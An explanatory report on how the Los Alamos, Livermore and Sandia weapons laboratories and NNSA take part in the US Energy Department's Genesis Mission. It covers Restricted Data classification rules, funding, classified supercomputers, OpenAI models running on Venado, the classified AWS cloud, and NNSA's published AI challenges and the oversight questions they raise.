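# The US nuclear weapons laboratories and classified research in the Genesis Mission

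## The weapons laboratories and their part in the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. It draws on the department's 17 national laboratories, most of which do open research in fields such as particle physics, materials and energy. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also design the country's nuclear weapons. They have some of the world's largest computers and decades of experimental data, which make them valuable to the Mission. But the Mission depends on pooling data, and the law bars these laboratories from showing much of theirs to anyone without a security clearance.

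### NNSA and its three laboratories

The weapons laboratories work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside the Energy Department that began work in 2000. It is semi-autonomous, meaning that its staff answer to its administrator, and through him to the Secretary of Energy, but not to the department's other officials. NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile, works against proliferation, responds to nuclear emergencies and supplies the Navy with reactors and fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Contractors run its sites. They employ about 60,000 people, most of them at the three laboratories, a test site in Nevada and four production sites, according to NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

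Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It still designs the nuclear explosive part of warheads, and it also makes their plutonium cores, called pits. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second, rival design laboratory. It runs the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that produces fusion. Sandia, based mainly in Albuquerque, engineers the parts around the nuclear explosive, including power sources and microelectronics that can withstand radiation. Non-nuclear parts make up the "overwhelming majority" of a weapon, according to NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*. All three laboratories also do a good deal of unclassified science.

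The laboratories have these computers because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing, with its last test in September 1992. Until then, a designer with doubts about a warhead could in principle have one fired underground. Since then, the laboratories have relied on stockpile stewardship, which means keeping the weapons safe and reliable through simulation and experiment. A warhead's materials change as they age, and working out whether the changes matter takes very large calculations, so from the mid-1990s the department bought a series of supercomputers for the purpose. The programme that pays for them, now called Advanced Simulation and Computing, supports a yearly assessment of the stockpile for the President and Congress. NNSA bases this assessment on experiments, weapons codes, high-performance computers and expert judgement. The largest machine is El Capitan at Livermore,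 which can do 1.8 quintillion calculations a second at its peak, according to Williams.

### Classification and Restricted Data

The US classifies information at three levels. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. For most government secrets, such as military plans, an executive order sets the rules, and an official has to decide that the information needs protection.

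Nuclear weapon information follows different rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved out of the category. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if nobody marks it as classified, so people call it "born secret". The government takes this to cover private work too, though no appeals court has ruled on that reading.

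The Energy Department's classification rule, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers how officials classify, mark and declassify such material. Many ordinary secrets are declassified on a schedule, but documents containing Restricted Data stay classified until an authorised person acts to release them. Restricted Data also carries one of the three classification levels, and the combination that matters most for the laboratories' AI work is Secret/Restricted Data, or S/RD.

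Under the "born secret" rule, an AI model's answer could be Restricted Data as soon as it appears, before anyone has reviewed it. A laboratory that wants to use AI on weapons questions therefore needs a classified network for the answers as well as the training data. Such a network is cut off from the public internet and authorised to hold Restricted Data.

### What the executive order sets up

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Its main creation is the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), which is to combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI models and agents, simulation tools, scientific datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. The order gave the Energy Department 60 days to list at least 20 "challenges",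 nationally important problems that AI might help solve, and 270 days to try to show the Platform working on at least one.

The order does not mention NNSA by name. The closest reference is in the opening section, which lists "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources that the Mission will combine. The challenges must span six fields, which include nuclear fission and fusion energy but not weapons. However, the order gives the Platform a national security mission, requires it to meet classification rules, and directs the Secretary to review which laboratories and production facilities could take part in AI-directed manufacturing. The Department of Energy's later description of the Mission names NNSA as one of the bodies that the programme unites.

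Under the order, the President's science adviser provides general leadership, and the Secretary of Energy carries the order out and may choose a political appointee to oversee daily operations. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page last updated in September 2026, names Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, as the Mission's director. Williams is also an under secretary, for nuclear security. The laboratories' part in the Mission is therefore split between competitions, which Gil can run, and NNSA's weapons work, over which he has no authority.

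### Open competition for projects

On 17 March 2026 six Department of Energy offices, not including NNSA, invited research teams to apply for about $294 million. The department's call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), offered nine-month Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000, during which a team has to show that AI gives a measurable advantage in some piece of research. Phase II awards run for three years, and the department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts their likely size at $6 million to $15 million each. The weapons laboratories could lead teams or join them on the same terms as the other national laboratories.

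Those terms suit open research. A Phase I team had to include at least two of three kinds of institution: national laboratories or scientific user facilities, companies, and universities or non-profits. A weapons laboratory therefore could not apply alone. Investigators did not have to be US citizens, and foreign institutions could join a team but not lead one. The Department of Energy said it would turn each winner's summary into a public abstract, and it expected teams to put their data and models on the Platform where practical, so that other authorised users could find and reuse them. Applicants with sensitive or proprietary data had to explain how they would protect it. The department's answers to applicants' questions, as of 15 April 2026, contain nothing on classified work. None of these conditions bans such work, and a cleared company could presumably have teamed up with Los Alamos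 on a secret project, but this funding was poorly suited to it.

The department announced 278 selections on 22 July 2026, and national laboratories lead 87 of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The three weapons laboratories account for 23 of those, about a quarter:

| Laboratory | Leads | Joins as partner | Subjects of the projects it leads |
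|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 10 | 19 | Particle physics, laser experiments, fusion targets, atmospheric modelling, cosmology, protein design, quantum control |
| Los Alamos | 7 | 19 | Nuclear fuel qualification, fusion materials, rock fracture, underground energy recovery, AI-written code, water prediction |
| Sandia | 6 | 17 | Statistical reasoning, fusion materials, critical minerals, fluid flow, clouds and aerosols, geothermal energy |

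The figures come from DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI focused Genesis Mission* (2026), Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026), and Sandia Lab News' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects* (2026). The DanvilleSanRamon article is a local news report that draws on a Livermore press release. The partner counts may overlap, since two of the laboratories could be on the same team. One of Sandia's partnerships is a Phase II project to design and license nuclear power plants faster.

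None of the 23 project titles or descriptions mentions weapons, though Los Alamos lists national security among the things its projects will advance. The projects are civilian science, but some of the skills surely carry over. A laboratory that learns to predict how fusion materials fail, or to have AI write reliable scientific code, can use the same methods in classified work. The projects are also small. If all 23 are Phase I awards, as the announcements suggest, they total at most about $17 million, which the laboratories share with their partners. Selection was only an invitation to negotiate, and the department could still withdraw it.

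Other awards in the competition were far larger. The largest of the July selections, according to the Department of Energy, was a three-year, $60 million investment in nuclear energy. On 8 October 2026 the department announced 12 more Phase II projects, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Institutions other than the weapons laboratories lead at least nine of the 12. They include the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, several universities, and two civilian national laboratories, Fermilab and Lawrence Berkeley.

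### NNSA's own research

NNSA started on its own track a week after the executive order. On 1 December 2025 it published a request for information called "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". Agencies use such requests to find out what outside organisations could offer before they write any contracts, and no money changes hands. This one went to AI developers, cloud companies, think tanks and universities, with replies due by 23 January 2026. In its press release, NNSA (2025) listed four areas of interest:

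- developing and running AI on classified systems
- selecting and managing data to train AI on
- building and improving the models
- how partnerships with outside organisations would work in practice

The release says NNSA's part in the Mission includes "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and improving its work against proliferation. It also says NNSA wants partners to help develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", but does not explain what "self-improving" means.

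Williams has emphasised speed across NNSA's whole programme, not just in AI. In April 2026 he told a House subcommittee that NNSA would no longer define itself only by scientific stewardship and would concentrate on producing weapons. He described a team, set up in 2025, that aims to demonstrate new weapon systems within two years and deliver something usable within another two. He presented Genesis as one way to achieve this. He said NNSA would use its computing power to take advantage of the Mission and would invest in projects that ultimately speed up the discovery, optimisation and manufacture of new materials and weapon designs. He was requesting funding at the time, and when discussing Genesis he gave no example of a weapons task that AI had already shortened, so his testimony is better evidence of NNSA's aims for AI than of its results.

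NNSA is also helping to build the common infrastructure. The March funding call describes two early parts of the Platform, a shared research cloud and a consortium that develops AI models for science. According to the call, the people responsible for them are working with NNSA-funded teams to build the rest. The Department of Energy also describes a data team that prepares scientific data from the department and NNSA, and an infrastructure team that connects research facilities from both.

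In July 2026, Gil said that NNSA would combine shared AI infrastructure with research challenges specific to its mission, ExchangeMonitor reported in *Gil* (2026). He also announced new and reworked national security challenges at that month's Genesis summit, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. This division of labour makes sense in principle, since NNSA does not have to build its own AI agents and data tools from scratch. It is less clear how much NNSA can share, because its most important data cannot leave classified networks.

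### The money

NNSA asked Congress for $32.8 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Of that, $27.4 billion is for Weapons Activities, the account that pays for designing, making and maintaining warheads. This is 35% more than the account's regular 2026 funding. However, a separate 2025 law gave the account another $3.9 billion, and NNSA expected to commit most of it in 2026. If that extra money is included in the 2026 total, the increase is about 13%.

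NNSA's summary tables for the request have no line labelled Genesis or AI. Such spending would most naturally fall under broad programmes such as Stockpile Research, Technology and Engineering, which would get $4.6 billion, up 38%, and Information Technology and Cybersecurity, which would get $935 million, up 36%. In his remarks on Genesis, Williams cited $910 million for Advanced Simulation and Computing, but that request covers the whole supercomputing programme, which NNSA would need with or without Genesis, so it should not be read as NNSA's Genesis budget. Any smaller AI item would be in the detailed volume on Weapons Activities. Horwath (2026), in the Albuquerque Journal article *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, puts the entire Mission at $5 billion, which does not show NNSA's share.

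Congress funds NNSA in two steps, authorising spending in one bill and providing the money in another. By 14 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the armed services committees of both chambers had approved authorisation bills close to NNSA's request. The House Appropriations Committee's bill, however, would provide $27.1 billion for NNSA, including $22.1 billion for Weapons Activities. The Weapons Activities amount is a fifth less than NNSA requested but about 8% above regular 2026 funding. As of that date, the Senate Appropriations Committee had not reported a bill, and none of the bills had become law.

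The committees still supported the Genesis Mission. In the report accompanying their cuts, House appropriators directed NNSA to support it through partnerships with industry and universities, modelled on the earlier programme that produced the department's current generation of supercomputers. The Senate Armed Services Committee praised the Mission in similar terms and told NNSA's administrator to brief Congress's defence committees on how the agency is using AI in weapons design and stockpile stewardship.

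## Classified computers and commercial AI models

Commercial AI models were running on the laboratories' classified computers before the Genesis Mission existed. Los Alamos agreed in January 2025 to put OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers, and they were running there by August, three months before the executive order. NNSA had also built or ordered its main classified supercomputers before the order. In computing, Genesis has mostly given a name and more urgency to work already under way.

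### The supercomputers

Three of the four large machines in the table are for classified work. The fourth, Vision, is unclassified, and Los Alamos ordered it at the same time as Mission.

| Machine | Run by | Network | Size | Date | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Classified | 1.8 quintillion calculations a second | Dedicated January 2025 | Simulation for stockpile stewardship |
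| Venado | Los Alamos | Classified since 2025 | 2,560 chips that pair a CPU with a GPU, and 920 CPU-only chips | Installed 2024 | AI and national security science, including how plutonium ages |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Classified only | 2,300 separate CPUs, plus GPU nodes (planned) | Full deployment 2027–2028 | Weapons simulation and AI |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Unclassified | AI capability similar to Mission's | Full deployment 2027–2028 | Basic science, energy, biomedicine |

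CPUs are general-purpose processors, and GPUs are the chips that perform most AI computation. The computer maker HPE built El Capitan and Venado and is building the other two. El Capitan uses AMD's processors, while the Los Alamos machines use NVIDIA's.

Venado is much the smaller of the two existing machines, and far slower than El Capitan when both are measured the same way. It ranked 22nd in the world in early 2026, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), Joshua Keating's account of a visit to Los Alamos. Keating gives Venado's speed as about 10 quintillion calculations a second, more than five times the figure for El Capitan, but the two figures count different kinds of arithmetic. El Capitan's is for calculations with numbers of about 16 digits, which physics simulations need. Venado's is for calculations with the much shorter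 numbers that AI models can work with, and a chip can do far more of these each second.

The local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs argues in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that Livermore's role in Genesis deserves close public attention because the lab has this computing power alongside secret data and large experiments. Los Alamos has published more than Livermore about commercial AI models.

### How OpenAI's models reached Venado

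Venado spent its first year on open science, including materials, disease treatment and the resilience of electricity grids. Mark Chadwick, Los Alamos National Laboratory's associate director for simulation, said in the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) that Los Alamos had always planned to move the computer to a secure network.

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models on the machine. These "reasoning" models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share them. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* adds that the company would review use cases selectively and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise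 on safety.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed security brought locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos, Vox reported. They contained the weights of o3, then the newest o-series model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds, so anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model without the company. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was running o3. Vox dates the move to August, but the laboratory had said in May that it was already under way.

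ChatGPT users normally send their questions to OpenAI's servers, which send back answers. At Los Alamos, the model instead runs on Venado, on the same closed network as the data. Scientists type questions at their desktop computers, and because the network is closed, OpenAI does not receive the questions or the answers. Using an answer outside the network would presumably require the same classification review as any other document produced there. OpenAI could still learn something about how the model performs from its cleared researchers, but they are also bound by secrecy rules.

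Los Alamos therefore holds a working copy of the weights, and OpenAI keeps the original. OpenAI has to trust the laboratory to guard a very valuable file, and the laboratory has to trust software whose training it did not control. Los Alamos did not discuss in its announcements whether its staff may inspect the weights or train the model further. Answering questions does not change o3's weights, so use alone does not add secrets to them, but further training on secret data would change them and could make the model itself secret.

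The model can access only some of the laboratory's nuclear data. Vox reported that this includes some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons. But Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, showed Keating a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

### What scientists use it for

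In August 2025, Los Alamos named two uses, studying how plutonium ages and making sure that guardrails against biological threats work. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was using its computing power to support AI in analysing diagnostic data, optimising experiment design and improving how its facilities run. She was describing NNSA's computing in general, so o3 may not have done all of these things.

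Keating's interviews give a better sense of daily use, though not of results. Grider told him that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could search the secret data for ways to improve weapons as well as maintain them. The possible improvements he mentioned were a high explosive that does not go off when dropped and parts that are cheaper and safer to make.

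Grider also said that the laboratory can "take a weapon and give it the disease that we want", then blow it up a thousand different ways. This is simulation, which the laboratories did for decades before they had chatbots, so it should not count as evidence of what o3 can do.

Los Alamos has developed an AI agent called URSA (Universal Research and Scientific Agent) to help scientists propose hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the output. It runs on Venado, according to NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest because it sells the chips. An agent like this could save more time than a chatbot because it can start the next simulation without waiting for a person. It also needs more supervision, since an early mistake can carry through every later step.

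### Updates on a closed network

OpenAI can replace the model behind its public service overnight, but to replace the one on Venado, someone has to bring new weights into the laboratory and install them, presumably after the laboratory approves them. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and the weights reached Los Alamos in May, in the first such delivery. The laboratory announced in late August that o3 was running on the classified machine. The announcement called o3 the "latest" model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

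OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, and it is unclear which one Venado runs now. Los Alamos named o3 in August 2025, while NNSA (2025), in its own announcement, referred only to "o-series" models. A headline on the laboratory's news page from the second half of 2026 marks a year of the partnership and reports increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The laboratory now uses "super intelligence" as a label for AI in general and files its 2025 OpenAI announcement under that heading, so the phrase is not evidence of a newer or more powerful model.

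o3 is unlikely to have remained the laboratories' only model for weapons work for over a year while usage grew. If it did, their scientists have had far better AI for open work. A model on a closed network also cannot search the internet, and OpenAI cannot fix its faults remotely.

The move also cut off several open science projects that had been using Venado. Vox reported that this was a big reason for ordering two new machines.

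### Mission and Vision

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the Mission and Vision supercomputers on 28 October 2025, four weeks before the executive order. Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space" and replace Crossroads, which Los Alamos now uses for large weapons simulations. Mission is the fifth in NNSA's series of flagship supercomputers, which also includes El Capitan. Vision will take over the open research that Venado used to do. Its work will be unclassified, though some projects will concern national security.

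Vox reported that Mission and Vision would both start up in the summer of 2026. Los Alamos expected only a first server with NVIDIA's new Vera CPU that summer, for a test bed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), a two-rack system called Starlight, the first of Mission's three parts, was due later in 2026, with full deployment of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028. The laboratory had originally said that both would be operating in 2027. A third machine, Veritas, will arrive alongside them for research projects that the laboratory itself chooses.

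Most of the performance figures are design targets. Los Alamos expects each CPU to be more than three times as fast as those in Crossroads, and each GPU to have over 12 times the AI performance of Venado's. HPE promises that Mission as a whole will have four times the performance of the previous system. In early tests of the CPUs, NVIDIA reports more than three times the performance of those in Crossroads on Branson, an open-source program that simulates heat transfer, and seven times on URSA's workloads.

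Williams has claimed much more. When NNSA (2026) promoted the machines in July, he linked them to Genesis and said they would help cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". Faster chips alone would not achieve that speed-up, which is at least several thousand times. It would have to come from AI that replaces long simulations with quick estimates or makes many of them unnecessary. This may well be possible for particular tasks, but neither NNSA nor Los Alamos gave an example when announcing the hardware.

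### The Secret/Restricted Data cloud

Venado serves only the three weapons laboratories. NNSA's production plants also need to work with secret designs, and in June 2026 the agency opened a classified cloud meant to connect them with the laboratories. The cloud is a shared pool of computers and software that people at different sites can use over a network. NNSA (2026) announced it on 30 June with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's computing arm, and called it the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" to process S/RD.

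The authorisation permits users to store and work on Secret nuclear weapon information in the cloud. "Enterprise" appears to mean that it covers NNSA's whole network of sites rather than a single laboratory's system. The authorisation does not cover Top Secret material or give every user access to everything in the cloud. NNSA says design and production agencies will be able to use the same tools while keeping the boundaries their work requires. It lists the main kinds of work as product development and digital engineering, computing and simulation, and data analysis.

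NNSA also says the cloud will house its "inaugural Genesis Mission workloads". This probably means the first Genesis projects to run on a shared classified system. It cannot mean NNSA's first Genesis work of any kind, because six days earlier NNSA (2026) had credited the Mission with Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle.

The agency gave no separate reason for putting them there, but its general case for the cloud fits Genesis well. Williams said the cloud would connect "our labs, plants, and sites" and let them collaborate in real time with common tools. For AI to shorten the path from a design to a finished part, the people who design the part and the people who make it need to see the same data, and sharing data is slow when each site has a separate system. NNSA has not said which AI models the cloud will offer or how much computing power it has, so it is hard to compare with Venado.

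### Dependence on suppliers

NNSA therefore depends on a few companies. HPE builds the supercomputers, NVIDIA supplies the chips for those at Los Alamos, OpenAI supplied the model on Venado, and AWS is the cloud partner. The government led industry in advanced computing for most of the laboratories' history, but Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that in AI the laboratory finds itself "not in a leadership role".

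At a conference in Washington on 9 September 2026, NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, criticized how technology companies handle security. "Industry has not done enough," he said, according to Wilkinson (2026), *Nuclear agency's top IT official*, in the trade publication FedScoop. He said that companies push too much of the risk onto customers when they should be making their tools more secure. He also called it unacceptable that NNSA sometimes learns of a supplier's breach from the news.

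Wolff was referring to a case in which a small firm vetting a supplier for NNSA found an "incredible risk" that other checks had missed. NNSA is dropping the supplier, which provides systems, but Wolff said that much of the government and the economy still depends on it. He did not name the company, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that it was OpenAI, AWS or a maker of the supercomputers. The case is still relevant to classified networks, because cutting a network off from the internet makes it much harder for an outsider to break in but gives less protection against a flaw already in a product when the laboratory installs it.

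At an AWS event on 30 June, the day NNSA announced the cloud, Williams said that the usual federal procurement time of five to seven years no longer works for AI, according to Jamison (2026), in *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission*. He argued that agencies have to get better at buying what companies have already built, because the government cannot match private spending on AI. He also wants commercial clouds to replace NNSA's isolated development environments. NNSA's December 2025 request for information was an early step towards finding more partners.

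He is surely right that a model chosen five years before delivery would be useless. The laboratories can already go much faster. Only seven months passed between the agreement with OpenAI and the announcement that o3 was running on Venado, although Los Alamos already had the computer. But Wolff's example shows why speed could be dangerous, since routine checks missed the problem and specialists had to look more closely to find it. Wolff hopes that AI will make vetting cheaper and says early experiments are promising, but he still wants human experts to do the deeper reviews.

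In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its products. It remains unclear whether this changed which models the weapons laboratories may use. Anthropic was still part of the wider Mission in October 2026, when Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that it was among the companies contributing to a $2.4 billion package of AI tools and computing credits for the Genesis Mission Consortium. Approval to use a company's models on a classified network is a separate decision.

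A similar dispute with OpenAI would probably not disable the model on Venado, because the weights are already on the laboratory's machine and the company cannot reach them over the internet. But OpenAI could refuse to supply newer models. Its promise to review use cases also gives it some say over what the laboratories do with its models, though how much depends on contract terms not detailed in the public announcements.

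## The published national security uses

The government has published two lists of challenges for the Genesis Mission, and both include work for NNSA. The lists are the fullest official account of what the agency wants AI to do, though almost everything in them is still a plan. The main result NNSA has shown publicly is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the three weapons laboratories designed with the help of AI.

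### The two lists

The Department of Energy published the first list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, in February 2026. It has 26 entries, each about a page long, and eight of them are for NNSA. An April fact sheet, the department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026), describes the challenges as stress tests for the Platform, with the general aim of cutting the time to a solution "from years to months".

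The second list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, has 33 entries from more than 15 agencies. The document has no date, but the White House announced the new challenges on 22 July 2026, the day of the Genesis summit, in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Six entries are for NNSA, one of them shared with the Pentagon.

| Purpose | February 2026 | July 2026 | Stated target |
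|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon components and systems | No separate entry | New entry, shared with the Pentagon | Development in months instead of years |
| Design and production | Own entry | Merged with experiments | "A fraction" of the usual time and cost (February only) |
| Experiments | Own entry | Merged with design and production | Fewer physical tests (February only, no figure) |
| Materials | Own entry | Own entry | New plutonium purification methods in days instead of months |
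| Safety rules and paperwork | Own entry | No entry | Planning and documentation time cut by over 50% |
| Historic records | Own entry | No entry | Manual cataloguing cut by a factor of about ten |
| Emergency response | Own entry | Own entry | Detection to response in hours instead of days |
| Forensics | Own entry | Own entry | Faster attribution, no figure |
| Proliferation | Own entry | Own entry, renamed | Detection in near real time |

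None of these targets has a deadline.

Articles about the February list give different numbers of nuclear challenges. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security, leaving out the materials entry. That entry is easy to miss because the department listed it on page 12, among the civilian challenges, and grouped the other seven at the end. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) names five challenges related to nuclear energy, but only as examples. Two are civilian, on reactors and fusion, and three are NNSA's.

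Neither the July list nor the White House announcement explains why NNSA's entries changed. A missing entry does not prove that the work has stopped. The department was still using the February list on the day of the summit. The 278 projects it selected that day address the list's 26 challenges, according to Mark Skinner of SSTI, a non-profit that follows science and technology policy. Historical data also still has a role in the merged July entry.

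### Weapon design, materials and production

The new weapon design entry covers conventional and nuclear weapons, from single components to full systems. The Pentagon would supply decades of validated data, and NNSA would supply simulation tools and computers. AI agents would turn requirements into a ready-to-run simulation, propose the most informative tests, and sort the results so that experts see the important ones first. The output would be a design and the evidence needed to certify it. Designers, physicists and engineers would "monitor and steer" the process, and the software would record why they made each choice. The department singles out large metal castings and forgings as a bottleneck.

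Much of this is preparatory work that engineers now do by hand. AI suits this work because an expert can check the set-up of a simulation before running it. Certification needs more caution because, without explosive tests, an error in the evidence could go unnoticed for years.

The February entry on design and production already proposed using AI to improve weapon designs and manufacturing together, so that NNSA could deliver new weapons sooner. The July list gives design its own entry, adds conventional weapons and involves the Pentagon.

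In the War on the Rocks article *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA's administrator wrote that he wants the extra speed to devise weapons beyond those the government already plans to build, quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions (Williams, 2026). He denied that this means an arms race. In his view the US is in a "capabilities race", and the ability to field tailored nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from introducing new ones of their own. But rivals could also respond by speeding up. The July entry uses that reasoning for the US, citing adversaries' efforts to accelerate their own weapon development as a reason to move faster.

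The February plan for design and production addresses what the department calls a slow and inefficient handoff between the laboratories that design a weapon and the plants that make it. AI would use historical design and production data to build a "digital twin" of the whole enterprise, a computer model that tracks the real one. If a designer changed a part, the model would estimate the effect on manufacturing, and problems in manufacturing would feed back into the design. People would stay involved, and an auditor could check the controls.

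In July the department described a looser collection of tools. AI agents would use stockpile data to compare design options, assess how easily a plant could make a part, plan production and logistics, and help evaluate existing weapons. The department wants to keep "weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgment".

For materials, AI would use simulations, sensor readings and decades of NNSA's own data. It would screen candidate materials, direct robotic laboratories to test them, and use the results to improve its predictions. It would also invent and test ways to purify plutonium and pass "only the best options" to scientists for review. Scientists would have the final say, but they might never see a good method that AI had wrongly rejected. In the February version, AI would also prepare packages of evidence that a material is fit for use, which several sites could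 approve. The July version does not mention these packages.

The department expects the materials work to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing", because sensors would catch faults during production. This could save a lot of time, but NNSA would rely more on the AI's predictions while collecting less of the test data that could show them to be wrong.

### Safety documents in hazardous facilities

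Among the February challenges, the one on "removing red tape" poses the clearest risk to workers. A hazardous nuclear facility needs a safety basis, a set of analyses and rules that show how it can operate safely. The department said that safety-basis processes are slow and fragmented, and that "mostly well-intended" policies no longer fit the urgency of NNSA's mission. It proposed using large language models and agents to read the safety requirements, carry out safety analyses, write the documents and continually produce work plans.

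Tri-Valley CAREs, the Livermore watchdog group, objects that such a tool could miss a hazard, rely on outdated records or get a requirement wrong, while presenting its answers as more certain than they are. In a building with radioactive material or high explosives, a bad summary could affect what protective equipment people wear and whether a dangerous job goes ahead. The group wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent checks, a record of uncertainty, and accountability when AI-assisted advice is wrong.

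The department's plan partly addresses this by calling for a trusted digital collection of the regulations, software to test the AI's outputs, "expert oversight" and a record of every search, analysis and decision. These measures would make it much easier to work out what went wrong after an accident. They would do less to prevent one, because the most dangerous error is probably a hazard that the AI never mentions. To catch that omission, a reviewer has to know the building and go back to the requirements, which takes up some of the time the AI saved. Doing this properly will make it hard to cut planning and documentation time by more than half.

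AI may also notice hazards that tired people overlook, so the objection is not decisive. A trial in which experts compared AI-written safety analyses with conventional ones would be more informative than either side's argument. The July list does not mention safety paperwork, and it is unclear whether NNSA is still pursuing the idea.

### Experiments

NNSA has more experiments to run than its facilities can handle. In February the department proposed an AI "facility operating system" to plan and schedule them, steer them in real time, and combine live measurements with simulations. This would yield more information from each experiment and require fewer expensive physical tests. The process would stop at approval gates until a person agreed to continue, and operators would have logs of what the system had done.

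None of this involves nuclear explosions. In experiments at Los Alamos's Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, for example, giant X-ray machines make high-speed films of imploding mock materials, according to Scientific American.

Tri-Valley CAREs worries that faster planning would pressure a facility to run more experiments than it can safely support. A system that mainly pursues speed could overlook staffing, maintenance and waste handling, which the people who work there understand well. The approval gates would help if operators felt free to say no, but less so if managers judged them by the number of experiments completed.

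The July entry does not mention approval gates or logs, but it describes the tools as "human-supervised". AI would now support the running of experiments, and the entry does not mention steering them in real time, so AI's role is arguably more modest. The entry also includes using historical information in weapon design, which was one purpose of February's separate challenge on eight decades of test records and research.

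### Emergencies, forensics and proliferation

NNSA's Nuclear Emergency Support Team responds to nuclear and radiological incidents, such as a suspected bomb or a release of radioactive material. The department says the team relies on manual review and on AI models that adapt poorly to new data. The proposed system would combine radiation sensors, environmental sensors, simulations and intelligence reports, and keep learning as it runs. It would give officials possible scenarios and risk estimates, with their uncertainties. The July version adds AI agents for semi-autonomous drones and robots, which would survey contested areas and take samples.

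In February the department said that the emergency system needed "rigorous red-teaming, and auditable human-approval workflows". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The July entry omits both requirements, though it still promises "transparent, auditable AI" and describes the system as support for decisions. The July forensics entry also no longer includes expert oversight, and the proliferation entry no longer includes red-teaming, though it still includes validation.

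The department has given no reason for these changes. NNSA's internal rules may still require red-teaming and human approval, and the weapon design and experiment entries do contain promises of human control. The missing wording matters most for the emergency system because that system will keep learning after it enters service, so a test beforehand is weak evidence of how it will behave after months of new data.

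Nuclear forensics means working out where nuclear material came from. AI would examine images and measurements of a sample, infer how someone processed the material, and help experts reconstruct a bomb from its debris. The February entry also covered radioactive material in a "dirty bomb", which spreads contamination without a nuclear explosion, and included a request for portable tools for a first look on site. The July version concentrates on special nuclear material and the debris of nuclear explosions, and includes field measurements to give officials an early answer.

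The proliferation challenge is to find signs that another country is secretly developing nuclear weapons. AI would search satellite images, sensor readings, open sources and government data for anomalies, then give analysts packages of evidence with confidence scores. The July version adds intelligence information and experimental data from research test sites. The department points out that growth in civilian nuclear power makes the task harder, because more legitimate activity will resemble a weapons programme. Analysts would still assess the evidence, and policymakers would decide how to respond.

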